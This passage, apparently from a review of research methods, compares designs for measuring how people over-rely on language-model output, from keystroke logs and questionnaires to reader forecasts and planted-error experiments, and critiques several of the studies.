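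It also cannot show overreliance, because the researchers had checked the AI text and removed anything misleading. Welzel and Vincent therefore call what they measured "adoption". They consider adoption a concern when, for example, writers don't realize how much the AI has shaped their text, when a teacher has set the task to elicit original reasoning, or when the result misrepresents the writer's views. A reader cannot identify any of these cases from the text alone.

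In a follow-up, four students wrote with a panel that showed how similar their writing was to AI text as they typed. One tried to lower the similarity, while another thought, "I could rely more on it". Neither response depended on the quality of the AI text, so such a panel could make people more aware of their reliance without making it more appropriate.

### Signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity

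A finished text shows little about how someone worked with the system. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people's clicks, scrolling and typing. If such signs were reliable, a system could detect overreliance while someone was still working.

In one study, 77 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three tasks. They ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts from the article and 20 false travel details, and to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, a person's overreliance score was the share of these errors that remained in their work. For the survival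 task, the score depended on how much worse they ranked items with the chatbot than without it.

The researchers cut the activity records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network and a clustering algorithm to group similar stretches. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed checks for consistency. Eighteen of those came from people with significantly high or low overreliance, and Liu and colleagues interpreted them as five patterns:

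- When planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- When summarizing or planning, some people with low overreliance began by carefully reading the task.
- When ranking, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot for each item. People with low overreliance read its answer and then finished the ranking on their own.
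- When summarizing, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while people with low overreliance changed particular words.
- When ranking, nine people with high overreliance hesitated and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer.

The last pattern is the most surprising, because asking questions looks like careful use. One person asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot had been told to defend its mistakes, so questioning it was unlikely to expose them. With a model that corrects itself when challenged, the same questions might show good judgment.

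The other patterns may also depend on the chatbot's errors. Pasting a whole paragraph is a sensible way to save time unless the paragraph is false. Liu and colleagues warn that difficult tasks, the 15-minute limit or low motivation could produce the same behavior as overreliance. Their participants also had to use the chatbot and knew that they might be paid less if they did not take the tasks seriously. Repeating the experiment with an accurate chatbot would show how often the supposed warning signs appear when people are right to rely on it.

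The study also assigned each stretch of activity the person's score for the whole task. Someone who checked nine facts and then carelessly accepted a tenth would have one score for both kinds of behavior, so the scores cannot show when the overreliance happened. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. For now, logs are more useful for forming hypotheses about why people missed a known error than for detecting overreliance when nobody knows the right answer.

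### Judging by outcomes

When nobody can say which output is correct, researchers can still ask whether using the system led to a good result. Ibrahim and colleagues redefine the main terms by outcome. Appropriate reliance means relying on the model and achieving the desired outcome, while overreliance means relying on it and not achieving that outcome. Underreliance means not relying on the model and missing the outcome, when relying on it was the only way to achieve it.

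The definition of overreliance seems too broad. If 100 people use a language model to write applications for a single job, 99 of them will not get it, and by this definition all 99 overrelied, even if the model improved every application. The definition of underreliance avoids this problem because it is based partly on what would have happened otherwise. The definition of overreliance could do the same by including only people who would have succeeded without the model.

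A randomized trial can show whether access to a model helps people on average, but not how many people relied on it too much, because nobody can observe the same person both using and not using the model for the same application. If half the people with access succeed and half the people without it succeed, the model may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have helped 20% of people and harmed another 20%.

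*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios. With a language model, they did no better than with their usual sources, and worse than the models did on their own.

An experiment could have missed this failure if it had shown people the model's best answer and counted how many accepted it. In a real conversation, a person may leave out a symptom, ask the wrong question or overlook the important part of a reply. The trial includes all of these errors, which makes it a better guide to ordinary use, but researchers need the conversations as well as the final result to tell which errors occurred.

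The trial still used written scenarios that researchers could score against an answer key. Real outcomes are harder to use. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the results of advice or planning may take days or weeks to appear, and by then many other things will have affected them. For personal advice, they suggest surveys of mood, stress and satisfaction with the decision. These surveys fit the purpose of such advice, but someone may feel satisfied because the model agreed with them, so a sycophantic model could score well.

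### Forecasts by readers of long answers

Another design tests what a reader believes after reading a long answer. According to *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), a language model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Someone reads the text, then sees a question and gives a probability to each possible answer. In its simplest form, the condition is

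$$\Pr\left[y=a\mid f_a(x,z)=p\right]=p$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is the text and *y* is the true answer. The function *f* describes how the reader turns the question and text into probabilities, and *fₐ* is the probability they give to answer *a*. If the condition holds, answers that readers give a 70% probability are right 70% of the time.

This turns the calibration of a whole text, which is hard to define, into the calibration of a set of probabilities, which researchers have long known how to score. They use proper scoring rules, under which people do best by answering honestly, as they do under the bidding rule. In one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50%, and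 0.30 if they say 100%.

Asking readers for forecasts can reveal false statements, omissions and misleading pictures, including faults that neither edit distance nor a check of each claim would find. If researchers ask readers of the doctor's summary whether the patient has any drug allergies, most will probably say it is unlikely, which is a bad forecast caused by the missing penicillin allergy. If they ask whether kidney function fell by more than ten points in two years, readers whom the flat-looking chart misled will be confident in the wrong answer.

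The result depends on who writes the questions. If nobody asks about allergies, their omission goes unnoticed. Each question also needs a true answer, so the design suits medical summaries and biographies better than poems or advice about whether to change jobs. The result also depends on the reader. A specialist may suspect from the drug list that something is missing, while a patient may not, so the same text can be calibrated for one and not for the other.

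Calibration alone is also too low a standard, because readers can achieve it by predicting the average rate of penicillin allergy for every patient. A proper scoring rule gives a better score to readers who can distinguish patients with the allergy from those without it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* uses such rules to train models to write text that helps readers make good forecasts. This would improve readers' beliefs but not necessarily their decisions, as the income experiment with classifiers showed.

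### Asking people how they rely on AI

Most experiments last an hour or two, but people can report on months of use in a questionnaire. Hossain and Nawmi developed one for students who write with generative AI. Its 20 statements cover five kinds of use, and students rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Kind of use | What it involves | Average rating from 382 undergraduates |
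|---|---|---|
| Critical evaluation | Checking AI text before using it | 5.11 |
| Dialogic | Developing ideas in conversation with the AI | 4.29 |
| Instrumental | Handing over limited jobs, such as rephrasing | 3.92 |
| Deliberate | Planning when and why to use AI | 3.54 |
| Dependent | Handing over most of the work and accepting the result | 2.64 |

The researchers had planned to treat deliberate use and critical evaluation as a single "strategic" type, but a model with five separate types fit the answers better than the other models they tried. Many students who said they check the AI's output did not say they plan their use of it. The questionnaire appeared to work the same way for men and women, for first-generation students and others, and for science and non-science majors, so researchers can compare average scores between these groups.

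Ratings of critical evaluation and dependent use were almost unrelated (r = −0.09), so how much students claimed to check AI text barely predicted whether they claimed to accept it by default. Hossain and Nawmi interpret this as evidence that the two are opposites, but opposites should have a strong negative correlation. One possible reason for the weak correlation is that students who rarely use AI have little occasion to do either.

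The main weakness is that people may not describe their behavior accurately. Only 17 of the 382 students had dependent use as their highest score. Fourteen students also gave interviews, and seven of them described dependent use, but always as something they had stopped doing. One said, "I used to use AI to do almost all of my assignments". Perhaps these students had changed, but a bad habit is also easier to admit once it is in the past. The high ratings for checking may also be inaccurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with sources, most participants never opened a link, though they were different people doing a different task.

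Similar answers can also have different causes. One interviewee limited their use of AI out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating, but the questionnaire could record this as deliberate planning. All 14 interviewees mixed several kinds of use depending on the task, so the scores describe tendencies rather than types of student.

The questionnaire doesn't require an answer key, so researchers can use it for essays with no correct answer, but they can't use it to tell whether a student's reliance is appropriate. Comparing students' questionnaire answers with records of how they wrote an essay would at least show whether the scores reflect their behavior.

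### Planted errors and adaptive explanations

In *Calibrating Trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Tennakoon, Danso and Zhao (2025) report the most ambitious test, which covers text, code and images in a single experiment. They assembled 5,000 AI outputs, half chosen to contain errors such as false dates, faulty algorithms and impossible anatomy. They recruited 360 people, divided equally into novices, intermediates and experts. Each person judged about 50 outputs with no explanations, fixed ones or adaptive ones. The fixed explanations were mostly types familiar from classifiers, such as SHAP values and LIME.

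The adaptive system first estimated the probability that an output was wrong, using features such as the model's confidence. It then selected an explanation based on that estimate, the person's expertise and the risk of the task. Tennakoon and colleagues report that adaptive explanations raised the share of errors people found by about 16 percentage points over no explanation and 8 over fixed explanations. They also report that trust matched reliability more closely and that decisions took no longer than with no explanation.

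The gains may not have come from adapting the explanations, because only the adaptive group benefited from the error estimates. In tests, the estimates ranked a wrong output as more doubtful than a right one about 84% of the time, so they were a good guide to which answers to reject. A simple warning on doubtful outputs might have worked just as well. Testing this would have required another group that saw the error estimate in the same form every time.

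A higher error detection rate isn't enough to show that trust is better calibrated, because people can find more errors by rejecting more of everything. Suppose someone judges 50 wrong outputs and 50 right ones, rejecting 30 of the wrong ones and accepting 40 of the right ones. If they become 16 percentage points more likely to reject any output, they will reject 38 of the wrong ones and accept 32 of the right ones. Their error detection rises from 60% to 76%, but they still judge 70 of the 100 outputs correctly. None of the study's four main outcomes measured the share of right outputs that people rejected.

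Better calibration could in principle rule this out, but the measure of calibration raises its own problem. The paper defines an output's reliability as

$$R=1-p_{\text{err}}$$

where *p*ₑᵣᵣ is the adaptive system's own estimate of the probability of error. If the researchers used this definition in their results, a person whom the system persuaded to share its estimate would look well calibrated even when the estimate was wrong. The results section refers to "actual output reliability", which could mean something else.

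The formula for predicting trust is also hard to reconcile with the study's aim. It is a weighted average of the output's reliability, the person's expertise *E* and the explanation's effectiveness *X*:

$$T=\alpha(1-p_{\text{err}})+\beta E+\gamma X$$

In this formula, a more effective explanation always raises trust. Suppose the three weights are equal, and an expert (*E* = 1) sees an output that is certainly wrong, so that trust should be 0. The best possible explanation (*X* = 1) gives a trust of 0.67 and a useless one (*X* = 0) gives 0.33. A system designed to match trust to reliability would choose the useless explanation, because the formula does not allow for an explanation that lowers trust by exposing an error. The researchers also fitted a separate prediction of trust to pilot data, which may have avoided this problem in practice.

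Several details of the experiment are unclear or inconsistent:

- The introduction mentions "over one hundred participants", while the rest of the paper gives 360.
- The abstract names GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion as the sources of the outputs. The description of the data instead lists GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a system that retrieves documents, none of which accounts for the images.
- The procedure assigns each person to one kind of explanation, but the statistical section describes the same people judging outputs "across conditions".
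- Fixed explanations stayed on the screen for 15 seconds. If people had to wait for them to finish, this could explain why they took longest to decide with fixed explanations.
- The paper lists ethics approval as "Not applicable", although the experiment had human participants.

Tennakoon and colleagues also tried to show that their results hold when errors are rarer. They replaced wrong outputs with right ones until only 20%, 10% or 5% were wrong. The advantage over fixed explanations in finding errors fell from 7.8 points at 20% to 4.2 at 5%. But error detection is measured only on the wrong outputs, so removing some of them at random and adding right ones should not systematically change it. People who rarely met an error might become less watchful, but the paper describes changing the set of items, not rerunning the experiment with new participants.

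Planting errors is still a good way to study open-ended output, because researchers then know what people should have noticed. However, the study provides little evidence that adaptive explanations calibrate trust. A convincing test would require redoing most of the study with clearer methods and a group that saw only the warnings.

### The seven designs compared

In the table, ground truth means whatever researchers must already know, or be able to check, to interpret the result.

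| Design | Required ground truth | Suitable tasks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding to use the system | Whether each output succeeds | Tasks with a clear target, such as diagrams or code with tests | One experiment with 577 people. Bids fell as errors rose, but nobody has compared them with people's own success rates |
| Share of output kept | None to measure adoption; the quality of the kept text to measure overreliance | Writing and code | One experiment with 47 writers. A full AI answer increased similarity, but the AI text contained no known errors |
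| Activity logs | Known errors, at least until researchers have validated the warning signs | Computer work that involves a chatbot | Five patterns from 77 people, with too little data for prediction |
| Outcomes | A measurable goal and a comparison group without the system | Health questions, planning and advice | A randomized trial in which language models did not help the public with medical scenarios |
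| Readers' forecasts | True answers to questions about the text | Summaries, reports and other factual writing | A formal definition that can also serve as a training objective |
| Questionnaires | None to describe habits; records of behavior to check the answers | Repeated use over months, such as student writing | Consistent answers from 382 students and 14 interviews, but no comparison with observed behavior |
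| Planted errors with adaptive explanations | The location of each error, and which outputs are right | Text, code and images that experts can check | One study reports large gains, but its design cannot separate adaptation from error warnings |
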